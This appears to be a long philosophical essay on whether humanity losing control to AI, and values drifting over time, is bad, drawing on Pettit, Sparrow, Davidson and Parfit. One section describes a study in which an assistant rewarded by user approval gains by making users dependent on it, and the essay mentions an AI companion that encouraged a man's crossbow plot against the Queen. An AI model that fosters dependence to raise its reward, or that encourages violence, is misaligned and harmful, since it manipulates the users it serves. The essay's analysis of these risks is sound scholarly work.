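One reply to Garfinkel is that humanity stands to lose the potential for control. A girl whose guardian gambles away her inheritance loses something real, even though she has never held the money. A bolder version adds that AI will end up controlling the future regardless, so humanity's only chance at control is to shape that transition. This version is less likely to be true because it asserts more, but it matters more if it is true.

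This reply explains how people could lose control that they never had, but not why having it would be good. Losing an inheritance is bad only if money is worth having, and the same goes for control. Garfinkel's history also concerns the whole species over the longest timescale. Over shorter periods, people have had a good deal of control. Parliaments abolished the slave trade, villages drained their marshes, and farmers chose what to plant even though nobody chose agriculture as a whole.

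Lack of control may also have been less dangerous for past generations than it will be for later ones, because human biology limited how far values could drift. A commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested that human values have not changed very much in 150,000 years, compared with how far they might have. Garfinkel agreed that biology strongly biases people towards certain values, and that AI systems would not need to share those biases. He thought the results of the AI revolution could be much worse by present standards than the results of farming were by hunter-gatherers' standards.

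### How one person loses control to an adviser

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much control a person loses to an AI system that can only give advice. In the paper's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later she follows them turn by turn and could not find the way alone. She still wants to get to the same places, and nobody has forced her to do anything.

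Oberman's model tracks reliance, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Reliance grows with use and fades with disuse. His index compares what the person could have secured alone at the start with what she can expect to secure now, and it judges both by what she wanted at the start. The loss has three parts:

loss = harm from past steering + guarantee given up − credit for a helpful adviser

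Past steering counts as a loss if the advice has already put her in a worse position. The guarantee given up is how much more she could lose from here if the adviser did its worst. The credit is how much better the adviser actually treats her than in that worst case.

Suppose a novelist values a day of writing at 1 and a wasted day at 0. Alone, she would write every day, but now she does whatever her assistant suggests on 40 percent of days. The assistant could waste all of those days, so the average she can guarantee herself has fallen from 1 a day to 0.6. But it always tells her to write, so she still averages 1. The index is therefore zero, because the 0.4 credit for what she gets on the assistant's days cancels the 0.4 she lost in guarantee. People who value control only for what it secures should accept that result, while people who think losing control is bad whatever follows should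 say that the credit hides the loss.

An adviser can cause this loss without planning to take over. In a numerical example, Oberman considers an assistant whose reward is the user's approval. A message that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 now, because it is slightly less helpful, but raises it by 0.01 in every later round, because people who rely on an assistant rate it more highly. If the assistant counts each round for 5 percent less than the round before, the later gains total 0.097 over fourteen rounds and 0.102 over fifteen. Building dependence therefore lowers the assistant's total reward in a conversation of fifteen rounds but raises it in one of sixteen. Real assistants and users are far more complicated, but the example shows how a harmless-looking change, such as giving an assistant a longer memory, could reward it for making people dependent.

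The index covers people whose wants stay the same while their power shrinks, which Oberman describes as "goals intact and hands tied". He leaves for future work the opposite case, in which people keep their power but their wants change. Chin and colleagues give the extreme example of Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old who, encouraged by an AI companion, went to the British Queen's residence with a crossbow in 2021 to kill her. They note that a person in this position experiences the changed goal as authentically his own.

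People in the caretaker world cannot act on their aims, whereas the contented descendants have different aims from their ancestors. We would record an enormous loss if we judged the descendants' lives by what their ancestors wanted, but none if we judged them by what they want themselves. We cannot decide which standard to use by measuring how much control people have.

### Freedom under a kind master

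In the republican tradition of political thought (unrelated to the American party), a slave is unfree even if a kind and lazy master lets him do as he pleases for his whole life, because the master could interfere at any moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans from ancient Rome to eighteenth-century America equated freedom with "not being stood over by anyone, even a benevolent and protective despot".

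Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of this view, holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the interests of those affected, as they themselves see them. So a government doesn't dominate its citizens by taxing them if they can challenge the tax and vote the government out. But a master dominates his slave even if he never interferes with him. *Digital Domination* (2025) notes that the slave will probably also adapt his behaviour to suit the master, who therefore controls him without doing anything.

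Applied to the caretaker world, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is free only if no one has unchecked power to interfere in their choices.
2. The caretakers have that power over everyone, whether or not they ever use it.
3. So people in the caretaker world are not free.
4. It is bad in itself for people to be unfree.
5. So the caretaker world is bad in one respect, however well people live there.

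Robert Sparrow defends most of this argument in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). "Friendly AI" refers to the hope that superintelligent machines could be designed to care about human interests. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked in 1970 that, if we are lucky, such machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind.

He considers several ways to defend friendliness, one of which is that the machine could ask people what they want and then do it. But on Pettit's account, power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", so those who hold it must justify themselves and lose it if they fail to convince. The final check on governments is that citizens can overthrow them. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that people couldn't overthrow a machine of that kind.

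Sparrow thinks people would not be free even if engineers could guarantee that the machine would never want to harm anyone, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. In his view, people would be free only if the machine were unable to act against human interests. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and he warns that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistakes in its idea of what people need. He concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

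Sparrow also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People who know that they survive only because a machine tolerates them would have reason to please it, much as dogs work to please their owners. However, this part of his case is about the effects of domination. If the inhabitants of the caretaker world never thought about the caretakers' power, they would still be dominated but would not be anxious about it.

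Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument about friendly AI would also apply to God, understood as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being. God could interfere in anyone's choices, nobody could overthrow God, and people could not meet God as equals. By Sparrow's reasoning, we should hope that God doesn't exist. Many people, including some atheists, would be glad if a perfectly good God existed, and Luck argues that they must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

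Luck also questions Sparrow's suspicion that a machine with built-in limits on its desires wouldn't be a genuine agent. You are an agent even though you probably cannot form the desire to torture a child for fun.

Believers could answer that being in God's power does take away some freedom, but that the loss is worth accepting. This would defeat Sparrow's conclusion that we should not want a friendly superintelligence at all, but not the weaker claim that the caretaker world is bad in one respect. The decisive premise is therefore the fourth, that being unfree is bad in itself. Its defenders can point out that most people wouldn't agree to become slaves even if they were guaranteed good treatment. But some doubt about this intuition is reasonable, because nobody in real life can rely on such a guarantee, and people who imagine kind masters may be unable to stop thinking about cruel ones.

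Pettit's definition of domination requires someone who dominates, so it may not cover drift. When a market gradually stops serving people, there may be no master, only millions of firms and customers responding to one another. The machines in the empty economy might have no will at all. Freedom as non-domination gives us a reason to object to the caretakers, but much less reason to object to a world that nobody runs.

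Collective self-government fills some of that gap. People can lack a master and still have no way of deciding together how to live. The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold ask whether we want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", where machines with better morals than ours guide us so skilfully that we don't notice the fences. They admit that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when societies banned slavery and child labour. But people brought about those bans themselves, by arguing with one another and changing their minds.

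The value of governing ourselves can't come mainly from each person's effect on the result, because in a country with 50 million voters, almost no one changes the outcome of an election. If self-government is good in itself, it is good to belong to a group that makes its own decisions, even when one's vote changes nothing. Many people feel this strongly about their country. For example, citizens of a colony may want independence even from an empire that governs them competently. It is less obvious that anyone feels this way about humanity, which has never governed itself as a single body.

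### The aristocracy, the good adviser and the representative

European aristocrats lost most of their power as industry grew, and few people now think this was a tragedy. Because the economy was expanding, many aristocrats continued to live well while their class declined, and other people gained a great deal. Humans might decline just as painlessly. AI systems with their own goals could come to own most things and make most decisions while still trading peacefully with people, under laws that protected everyone. Parents do not think it a disaster when their children grow up and pursue their own aims, and people might see these systems in the same way. If the systems are moral patients, their gains count too.

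But much of what the aristocrats lost was power over other people. Where the change was peaceful, they remained citizens, with the same vote and courts as everyone else. The equivalent for humanity would be a society that people and AI systems governed together as equals. In the caretaker world, people have lost power over themselves, and the history of the aristocracy gives no reason to think that loss is harmless.

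The comparison also assumes that people would have something to trade. If nobody needs human work, people would have to live on land, shares and savings, as many retired people do now. But if AI systems could own property and earned better returns on it than people did, the human share of wealth would shrink towards nothing. Tom Davidson is more optimistic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects humans to own the capital by default, to have AI systems invest it for them, and to be able to tax any wages AI systems earn at more than 50%. He worries more that a few people will own nearly all of the capital.

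Whether people could keep their property would depend on the law. Every individual today is far weaker than the rest of society, yet most of us don't live in fear, because the law protects us. Perhaps it could protect humans from much stronger AI systems in the same way. Sceptics ask whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. The law protects a weak person largely because other people, no stronger than she is, need the same protection and will enforce it. AI systems might need property law among themselves, but they could maintain it without including humans, just as slave-owning republics protected citizens' property and didn't let slaves own any. If humans had the law's protection only through the good will of AI systems, they would be in the position Sparrow describes.

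Davidson is calm about losing control for a different reason. He thinks handing decisions to AI could be good, because human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If AI systems were well aligned, they might do better in every respect, and refusing to let them could be a grave mistake. He compares human control in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He also thinks a handover could increase our effective control, because the world would turn out more as we want.

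In Chin and colleagues' terms, this is half right. People who want safe hospitals and clean rivers would achieve those goals more reliably with better help, but control also includes being able to set new goals later. A passenger who hires a pilot has more control over where she ends up than if she flew the plane herself, as long as she can change the destination. If she can't, she has less control, even if the pilot always takes her somewhere she enjoys.

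The comparison with a ten-year-old has a similar limit. Parents decide for a child partly so that she can one day decide for herself, and a court can remove parents who abuse their authority. A permanent guardianship over all adults, with no court above it, would need a much stronger defence than the fact that children decide badly. Davidson may be able to give one. The argument from freedom is only that losing self-government is a harm, and that harm is small compared with a nuclear war, if war is the alternative to the caretakers.

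Representative democracy raises a harder problem for the view that delegating to more capable decision-makers is a loss of freedom, because that view implies that nobody in a modern democracy is free. Voters already hand almost every decision to politicians, who hand many of them on to judges, regulators and central bankers. Few citizens could follow the models that a central bank uses to set interest rates.

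*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives the republican reply. An independent central bank avoids dominating citizens to the extent that their representatives can monitor it, contest its decisions and change its mandate, which legislators occasionally do. A formal right to overrule the bank would be useless if representatives couldn't use it in practice. When officials have too much power, reformers can restructure the office or replace the people in it, but if the problem comes from a vast gap in ability between people and AI systems, restructuring the office may not help.

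This reply works only if the gap in ability destroys the power to overrule. People often supervise experts who know far more than they do. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, but she can find out how many of his patients survive and ask another surgeon. Davidson suggests something similar for politics, where everyone would have an AI system that actively represents their interests. This would help less if the systems shared blind spots, and Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 percent of the market for business access to language models in 2025.

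People can hand over an enormous number of decisions without losing control, provided they can still tell when things go wrong and dismiss whoever is responsible. Delegation therefore doesn't refute the claim that losing control is bad. The caretaker world, by definition, doesn't meet this condition. Much of the practical dispute between Davidson and Sparrow is about the open question of whether a real society could still meet it after handing most of its decisions to far more capable machines.

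### Two identical worlds, one of them chosen

On the mixed view, drift is bad only when it is unchosen, so the strange heirs' world should be worse if people drifted into it than if they handed it over after a century of debate. We can test this by imagining that both histories lead to worlds that are alike in every detail, and that the records were lost so long ago that no one alive in either world can tell which history was theirs.

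The two results are the same, so the century of debate can't show that one is better than the other. Such a debate would usually be good evidence that its result is worth having, but here that evidence applies equally to both. The people who drifted also didn't miss a chance to get something better, since those who deliberated chose the same thing.

Perhaps the difference is that the people who came before were wronged. If one family sells its house and another comes home from abroad to find strangers living in theirs, the new occupants may be equally happy in both houses, but only the second family has a complaint. Earlier generations might likewise have had a right to be asked before the heirs replaced them. Violating that right would make the transition bad without making the heirs' world any worse. But this explanation fits undirected change awkwardly, because if no one directed the change,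 it is hard to say who wronged the earlier generations, just as no one wrongs the owners of a house that falls into the sea.

Another possibility is that the chosen history contains an achievement. Two people can enjoy the same view from a mountain when one climbed it and the other was flown to the top, but only the climber has achieved something. A civilisation that deliberately remade itself would likewise have done something remarkable, and choosing could be one of Moore's necessary parts, worth little alone but essential to the value of the whole. On this account, the world that people drifted into lacks something good, but it doesn't follow that it contains anything bad, just as being flown up the mountain isn't bad merely because it involves no climb.

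History is also a problem for the mixed view. According to Garfinkel, most of the largest changes in history were unchosen, and some seem to leave nothing to regret. For example, nobody decided that English should lose most of its case endings. A monk in the year 1000 who loved his language might have been dismayed to hear ours, but it is hard to see what was bad about the change. If unchosen drift were bad in itself, this change would have to be at least slightly bad. Defenders of the view can limit it to changes in what people care about most, but they would then have to explain why choice matters only there.

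It is also unclear who would have to choose. If the debate lasts a century, almost everyone who began it will die before it ends. Some people will vote against the result, and those born afterwards will have had no vote. The voters' aims may also have changed if they spent the century talking to machines that gained from changing them.

Choosing their world doesn't make people free either. Suppose a population votes, after careful thought, to live under the caretakers permanently. By Pettit's standard, the caretakers dominate them from then on, just as a man who freely signs himself into slavery is a slave once he has signed. The change is acceptable on the mixed view but not on Sparrow's, so people who find both views attractive must decide which matters more to them.

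Many people also come to accept things they never chose, such as their native language or country of birth. Their acceptance carries more weight if they could have changed things and decided not to. Similarly, a world that people never chose, but can still examine and change, may be more truly theirs than one that their ancestors chose after long debate and made impossible to change. The strange heirs can examine and change their world however they came to power, but humans living among them can do so only if the heirs give them a share in the decisions.

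## Who is harmed when the world stops matching what people want

A harm has to be bad for somebody. If losing control is bad, it is bad for the people who lose it. It is less clear who is harmed when the world drifts away from what people want, because the drift may take centuries. It could harm people alive now who care how the far future goes, people who live through the change and stop feeling at home in their society, or people born into the world that results.

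Whether any of them lose out depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) described three kinds of theory. In hedonist theories, a life goes better the more its pleasure outweighs its pain. In desire-fulfilment theories, also called preference theories, it goes better the more the person gets what she wants. In objective-list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge and being a good parent among the good things, and deception and the loss of liberty among the bad ones.

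The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives you the experience of writing a great novel, without your ever finding out that you didn't write one. *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. A desire theorist can explain why, since you wanted to write a novel, not just to feel as if you had. A hedonist has to say that you have lost nothing, and that we are reluctant to plug in because we have a habit of valuing activities for their own sake, which usually makes life more pleasant. The dispute matters for drift because nobody alive now will find out whether the world in the year 3000 matches what they wanted.

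### People who care about a future they will not see

Many people would like there to be human beings a thousand years from now who still make music and argue about politics. The argument that drift harms them runs as follows:

1. Some people alive now want the far future to have certain features.
2. If something a person wants does not come about, that is bad for her, even if she never learns of it.
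3. Drift will produce a future without those features.
4. So drift harms those people.

Drift may disappoint fewer people than this suggests, because many wants are conditional. Parfit gives the example of wanting to swim when the moon rises, but only if one still feels like it by then. Similarly, what people want for their descendants often depends on what the descendants will want. A farmer may hope that his family keeps the farm, but only if they enjoy farming. If his great-grandchildren don't enjoy it and sell the farm, his hope has not been disappointed. The argument applies only to people who want the future to have certain features regardless of what its inhabitants think.

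Parfit gave a well-known counterexample to the claim that an unmet want is always bad for the person who has it. He imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows they will never meet again. In the appendix version, the stranger has an apparently fatal disease and later recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If fulfilling any desire benefits the person who has it, the stranger's recovery improved Parfit's life. He found this implausible and rejected the theory that implies it. The same objection may apply to a wish that people in the year 3000 should still sing, since that is also a wish about strangers.

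Parfit responds by counting only a person's desires about her own life, a view he calls the Success Theory. He illustrates it with an exile who can never hear from his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, this is terrible for the child but does not make the exile's life go worse. If instead the children's lives go badly because of how he raised them, he has failed at something he spent years trying to do. Parfit thinks a Success Theorist should count that failure as bad for the exile, even though he never learns of it.

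The same distinction applies to wishes about the future. On the Success Theory, a flood that destroys Venice after someone's death doesn't harm her if she merely wanted the city to survive, but it does if she worked for fifty years to save it, because her work turns out to have been in vain. Likewise, drift doesn't harm a person who simply hopes that human beings will still govern themselves in a thousand years, but it does harm a campaigner who gave her career to that cause.

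If drift harmed people only by defeating their efforts to prevent it, that would be an odd reason to oppose it. The total harm would grow with the number of people who had tried to prevent it, and there would be none if nobody had tried. An engineer who had devoted his career to replacing humanity with machines would benefit from the same future, because his efforts would have succeeded.

Counting only desires about one's own life may also leave out too much. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, observes that many people care as deeply about their team winning as about much of what happens to them, and that a win seems good for them. He says there is still no generally accepted way to decide which distant desires count. People can perhaps support humanity as fans support a team, though fans usually see the win and enjoy it. A closer comparison is a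 fan who dies at half-time, and it is much less obvious that a goal in the second half makes his life better.

Slow drift takes longer than a lifetime, so the argument works only if later events can harm the dead. Parfit argues that anyone who accepts the case of the exile should accept this too. Death guarantees that the exile will never learn how his children turned out, but he would never have learned it anyway. If his ignorance didn't protect him from harm while he was alive, it is hard to see why dying would. In 1980, the philosopher Mark Overvold proposed a stricter rule that counts only desires for things that can happen while the person exists. Under this rule, nothing that happens in the year 3000 can harm anyone alive today.

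The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a puzzle about when such a harm would occur. If it occurs before the person dies, the event seems to do its damage before it happens, and if it occurs afterwards, there is nobody left to harm. Parfit's treatment of Venice suggests an answer. The flood shows that fifty years of work was going to fail, rather than spoiling that work retroactively, so the life went less well than people had believed.

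Another objection is that the dead can't be harmed because they no longer want anything, and fulfilling a desire you no longer have does nothing for you. But someone who loses interest in Venice because he has changed his mind has rejected the ideal behind his old wish, while someone who dies still caring about Venice has not. Steven Luper also defends the view that later events can be good or bad for the dead, and he points to how far people go to carry out someone's last wishes. That practice is weak evidence, though, since people could have reason to keep it up for the sake of the living, who would like to rely on it themselves.

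Even if all of this is right, the harm is limited by how many people today have unconditional wishes about the future and how much those wishes matter to them. If the world became one they would hate, it would disappoint the same few billion people whether it lasted a century or a million years. Anyone who thinks the longer period would be far worse must be objecting to something other than the frustration of those wishes.

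Hedonists can't count any of this as harm. They can count the dread people feel now about the future, but a false rumour of drift would cause as much dread as a true one.

### People who no longer feel at home

A woman of seventy might have lived through most of the change described at the start, as machines took over one business decision after another. She can afford everything she needs. The council replies to her letters within seconds, but no councillor reads them. She can't follow her grandchildren's jokes, and the trade she taught for thirty years no longer exists. Her case is easier than that of the dead or the unborn because she exists, knows what has happened, and can suffer from it.

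Philosophers discuss losses like hers as alienation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* defines it as a problematic separation between a self and something else, where the two belong together. Separation alone is not alienation. Nothing is wrong if a Spanish architect takes no interest in the constitutional ties between New Zealand and the island of Niue, but something has gone wrong if she stops caring about architecture, her lifelong vocation. Calling the woman of seventy alienated therefore assumes that she and her society ought to fit together.

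A person can feel estranged without being estranged, or be estranged without feeling it. Hegel thought that modern society was a home for its members, because they could realise themselves in it as relatives, workers and citizens, but that many failed to see this. Marx thought that workers under capitalism both felt estranged and were. In the 1960s Herbert Marcuse described people in rich societies who were happy with their situation although they were estranged from a properly human life. If Hegel was right, people need to see their society differently, whereas if Marx was right, they need to change it.

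The woman's distress is bad for her on any of these diagnoses, and a hedonist can agree. But it may not show that anything is wrong with the new society. A landowner who felt lost in a country where his servants could vote was suffering because the country had improved. And if her grandchildren feel at home, that doesn't show that the society is good, because they could be the people Marcuse described.

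To tell whether people are estranged, and not only whether they feel estranged, we need a standard for which separations are bad. The traditional standard is human nature. If human beings by nature need to cooperate on shared work, then a society that runs without them cuts them off from part of themselves, even if they enjoy the leisure. Someone who denies that people have this need could agree on every fact about this society and still conclude that its members are not estranged.

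In *Alienation*, Jaeggi (2014) tries to avoid relying on a theory of human nature. She asks whether people can make their actions, roles and wishes their own, a process she calls appropriation. It can fail when people lose control over their own lives, cannot identify with their social roles, experience some of their own desires as alien, or become indifferent to projects that used to matter to them. The woman of seventy plausibly suffers from at least the first two of these failures.

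On this account, a world can be strange without being alienating. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Entfremdung*, the book's German original, Jaeggi thinks the world is foreign to us at first and we make it ours by what we do in it. Immigrants often manage this. Someone who can't read the signs when she arrives in a city may be running a shop there ten years later. Drift harms people if it prevents them from making the world their own, either by changing things faster than they can learn them or by leaving them no role to take up.

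One difficulty with Jaeggi's standard is that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out, modern culture's high regard for directing one's own life doesn't prove that doing so is valuable. The standard is therefore easier to defend when we apply it to people who share that culture, such as the woman of seventy, than to strange heirs who may care about something else.

Alienation helps with a problem that the republican idea of freedom left open, the market with no master. Marx described how things people make can escape their control, so that under capitalism man is "governed by the products of his own hand". For example, everyone may treat market forces as beyond human control. The Encyclopedia calls this fetishism and treats it as one form of alienation. It fits undirected optimisation well, because nobody has to intend it. *Alienation, Freedom, and Dignity* separates prudential questions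 about alienation, which concern what is bad for the alienated person, from moral ones. So the woman of seventy could be much worse off even though nobody has wronged her.

People can disagree about what exactly has harmed her. *Theories of Alienation* (Henning, 2025) traces three traditions of thought about alienation. The conservative tradition, which begins with Rousseau, explains alienation by change and rests on nostalgia. The liberal tradition, which includes Jaeggi, explains it by loss of control. The Aristotelian tradition, which includes Marx, explains it by people's failure to flourish.

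Only the conservative explanation makes change itself the source of the harm, and that harm doesn't last. It affects people who remember the old world, but not their grandchildren, who never knew it. If the change is slow enough, each generation may notice only a little of it. On the other two explanations, drift is bad because people lack control or fail to flourish, and the harm can continue for as long as that is true.

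### People born into the changed world

A clerk in Leeds might lose her job to a computer program, move to Bristol and have a daughter with a man she meets there. If the firm had kept its clerks, that daughter would never have existed. Every large change in how people work affects who meets whom and when they have children. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that even a split-second delay would very probably have produced a different child, because a different sperm would have reached the egg. Parfit thought it plausible that within three centuries of a change of policy, nobody living in a community would have been born without that change. He asked how many of us could say we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

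Someone born three centuries into the drift might enjoy a life that people today would find empty. Without the drift, she would never have existed. If her life is worth living, it is not worse for her than never existing, so the drift has not made her worse off. This is the non-identity problem, and it applies equally to everyone around her.

Parfit's example is a community that uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. The quality of life is slightly higher for three centuries than it would have been with conservation, then much lower for many centuries. The choice is worse for nobody who ever lives, because the later people would not have existed without it. Parfit still thought there was clearly a moral reason against the choice, so he rejected the view that "what is bad must be bad for someone".

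He suggested that, when the same number of people would live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle lets us object to the contented descendants if their lives are worse than those of the people they replaced, but not to the strange heirs, whose lives are as good as anyone could ask.

The non-identity problem doesn't rule out all harm to future people, however. Parfit also describes someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. That child would have existed anyway, so the careless act harms her in the ordinary way. Drift can harm every generation in this way because it continues after people are born. A man born in 2150 may owe his existence to earlier automation, but he would have existed without the automation that takes away his livelihood in 2185. Drift can also harm people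 by bringing them into lives not worth living.

Some philosophers go further and hold that an event can harm a person without making her worse off than she would have been, as long as it leaves her in a bad condition, such as servitude. An objective-list theorist may find this natural, since she already has a list of bad conditions. But the supposed victims may not agree that they were harmed. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a man whose mother had been fourteen when she had him wrote angrily to *The Times* that his early years had been hard but he was glad to be alive. Parfit thought it would have been better if the mother had waited and had a different child later, but he denied that this was because of anything she had done to her son. Even if the man had a right to a better start in life, he could waive it. The contented descendants would presumably also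 be glad to be alive.

Another approach compares the two populations as wholes instead of looking for individual victims. The simplest version adds up everyone's well-being and ranks the population with the larger total as better. By that measure, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A world of Bostrom's conscious drudges, who have no friendship or play, would then be better than a flourishing human world if their lives were barely worth living and there were enough of them.

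As a middle way, Parfit (2017) proposed in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* that being brought into existence with a good life counts as a benefit, even though not existing would not have been worse for anyone. The objection to using up the resources is then that conserving them would have given people greater benefits. But the people who would have received those benefits never exist, so the choice is still not a misfortune for anyone.

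The theories of well-being give different verdicts on each group:

| Group | Hedonism | Desire-fulfilment theories | Objective-list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now who care about the far future | Only their present worry counts | Drift harms them if distant wishes count; on the Success Theory, only if their own projects fail | Drift harms them if achievement is on the list and their life's work comes to nothing |
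| People who live through the change | Drift harms them as far as it makes them less happy | Drift harms them as far as they lose what they want for their own lives | Drift harms them if they lose something on the list, even if they don't mind |
| People born into the changed world | Not worse off than if there had been no drift, if their lives are pleasant overall | Not worse off, if they mostly get what they themselves want | Not worse off, if life is worth living, though it may lack important goods |

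The last row covers only the drift that came before these people. Later changes can harm them in the same ways they can harm anyone else.

### A bad outcome without a victim

The caretaker world has the clearest victims. Its people want a say and don't have one, which is bad for them on a desire-fulfilment theory and on any objective list that includes running one's own life. On a hedonist theory, they are harmed only if lacking a say makes them unhappy. The non-identity problem doesn't excuse the caretakers, even for people born under their rule, because they could hand back power tomorrow and the same people would benefit. But the harm comes from disempowerment. There is almost no drift, because the world otherwise matches what its people want.

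No one is left to be harmed by an economy that machines keep running after the last people have died. People may have been harmed earlier if machines outbid them for food and land, but not if they had simply stopped having children. The economy would be equally empty in both cases, and anyone who finds it terrible even in the second case must be objecting to something other than harm to people.

The strange heirs are not harmed either. They enjoy their lives, get what they want and, since they are flourishing, should have most of what belongs on a reasonable list of things that make a life good. Any victims are human: people who worked to prevent the heirs from taking over, people who lived through the change and could find no place in it, and perhaps people who live among the heirs without a share in decisions.

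Theories of well-being disagree most about the contented descendants. A hedonist would say they are doing well. They also get what they want, though a desire theorist may have doubts about wants that undirected optimisation has produced. Only an objective-list theorist can say outright that their lives lack something. Even she can't say that the early drift made them worse off, because they would not exist without it, so she can call them victims only if she accepts that a person can be harmed without being made worse off.

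Drift can harm people, but the harm varies from world to world, and sometimes there is none. Anyone who holds that drift is bad in itself, and so bad in every case, therefore has to explain how it can be bad even when it harms no one.

The one exception follows from the theory that Parfit rejected, which holds that any unmet desire is bad for the people who have it, however remote the thing they want. If that theory is right, a world that departs from what people want is bad for them just because it departs. A defender of the theory can say both that drift is bad in itself and that it has victims. But she must also accept that the stranger's recovery made Parfit's life better, and that the badness of a million years of drift depends on how strongly the people of one period happened to feel about it.

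Most defenders will do better to say that the outcome is bad, though not bad for anyone. This claim is coherent. The encyclopedia's entry on well-being gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. It also describes an opposing view, welfarism, which holds that only well-being ultimately matters. A welfarist can accept everything Parfit says about non-identity and still see nothing to regret in the strange heirs' world, because Parfit's principle compares how well people's lives go. To show that the heirs' world is bad, a defender has to reject welfarism and name something valuable that is missing from a world where everyone is doing well.

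## When people's preferences change along with the world

When a river port silts up, the town can dig a canal, or its children can grow up with no interest in boats. Nobody ends up frustrated either way, but only the canal gives the town what it originally wanted. Theories of well-being disagree so much about the contented descendants because those descendants are like the town's children. Their preferences have changed along with their world, which is far from what people want today.

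### Whose preferences count

Suppose the descendants spend most of each day playing short games. Thousands of firms have refined these games over two centuries, keeping whatever brought players back. The descendants seldom read, argue or make anything, and few of their friendships last a year. In surveys, nearly all of them say they are happy. They could vote to restrict the games, but hardly anyone suggests it.

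This world has drifted very far from the preferences of people alive today, but not at all from those of their descendants.

We can also ask what people would prefer if they knew the relevant facts, had tried the alternatives and had thought carefully. Suppose the descendants spent five years with books, lasting friendships and difficult work, and then chose how to live. If they went back to the games without regret, their world would not have drifted by this standard either. If they were appalled at what they had been missing, it would have drifted badly, even though every survey had shown they were satisfied.

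People today could reflect too, and they might reach a different answer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences transform the person who has them. Becoming a parent is a common example, because people can't fully know beforehand what it will be like or what they will care about afterwards. Someone from our time who lived among the descendants long enough to understand the games might love the games by then. People who start from our lives and people who start from the descendants' lives could therefore reach different verdicts, even after informed reflection.

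Whose preferences we use to measure drift affects the claim that drift is bad in itself. A defender who uses present preferences has to explain why ours should set the standard when those of the villager of 1300 did not. If she uses the preferences of whoever lives in the world, she has no objection to the contented descendants' world. Using informed preferences avoids both problems but changes the objection. The descendants' world would then be bad because they would reject it if they understood it better, and its distance from what we want would be at most a sign of that.

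### Approval at every step

A society can move a long way without anyone objecting. Suppose every possible society has a place on a scale from 0 to 100, and the first generation lives at 0 and thinks 0 is ideal. Each generation accepts a change of 5 points from its own ideal and would refuse anything larger. Its children grow up in the changed world and consider it ideal.

The first generation moves the world from 0 to 5. Its children think 5 is ideal and move the world to 10, and their children move it to 15. After 12 steps, which would take 360 years at thirty years a generation, the world is at 60. The first generation would have refused a move from 0 to 60, because it is twelve times the largest change they would accept. But nobody has lived more than 5 points from their own ideal, and no one has objected.

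The result depends on a steady push in one direction, which could come from a market that rewards the same habits for centuries. If each generation were as likely to move back as forward, the world would end up only about 14 points from the start on average. The result depends less on children adapting completely. If their ideal were halfway between their parents' ideal and the new world, the world would still be at 32.5 after 12 steps.

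A fixed limit, such as a constitution that forbids any society more than 20 points from the founders' ideal, would stop the process after four steps. But suppose 0 stands for a society that takes slavery for granted and 60 for one that bans it. The numbers are the same and each generation still accepts only a small change, but the constitution would now protect slavery.

We therefore can't tell from the size of the change alone whether a society has learned something or lost something. We also need to know why each generation changed its mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about training AI on people's moral judgements, which often shift over time. Some shifts are legitimate, such as when a later judgement reflects a better-formed preference, and others are not, such as when a person has stopped considering all the information. Designers have to understand what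 caused a shift to decide which judgements an AI system should follow.

The unbroken record of approval is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the twelve approvals are not independent. Agreement among twelve doctors is strong evidence when each examines the patient separately, but each generation here judges the latest step by an ideal it acquired from the previous step.

### Wants that adjust to what is available

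The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The book is about what he called adaptive preferences, wants that people unknowingly adjust to fit what they can get. Elster distinguished these from the wants of someone who deliberately trains herself to desire less, as a Stoic might. He thought adaptive preferences were a serious problem for utilitarians, because a society judged only by how many wants it satisfied could succeed by discouraging people from wanting much.

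Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and sex discrimination in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One of the women she describes, Jayamma, spent years carrying bricks at a kiln in southern India. Only men could move on to better-paid work there. Jayamma seemed to accept this as the way things were, but her lack of complaint was poor evidence that the arrangement was good for her.

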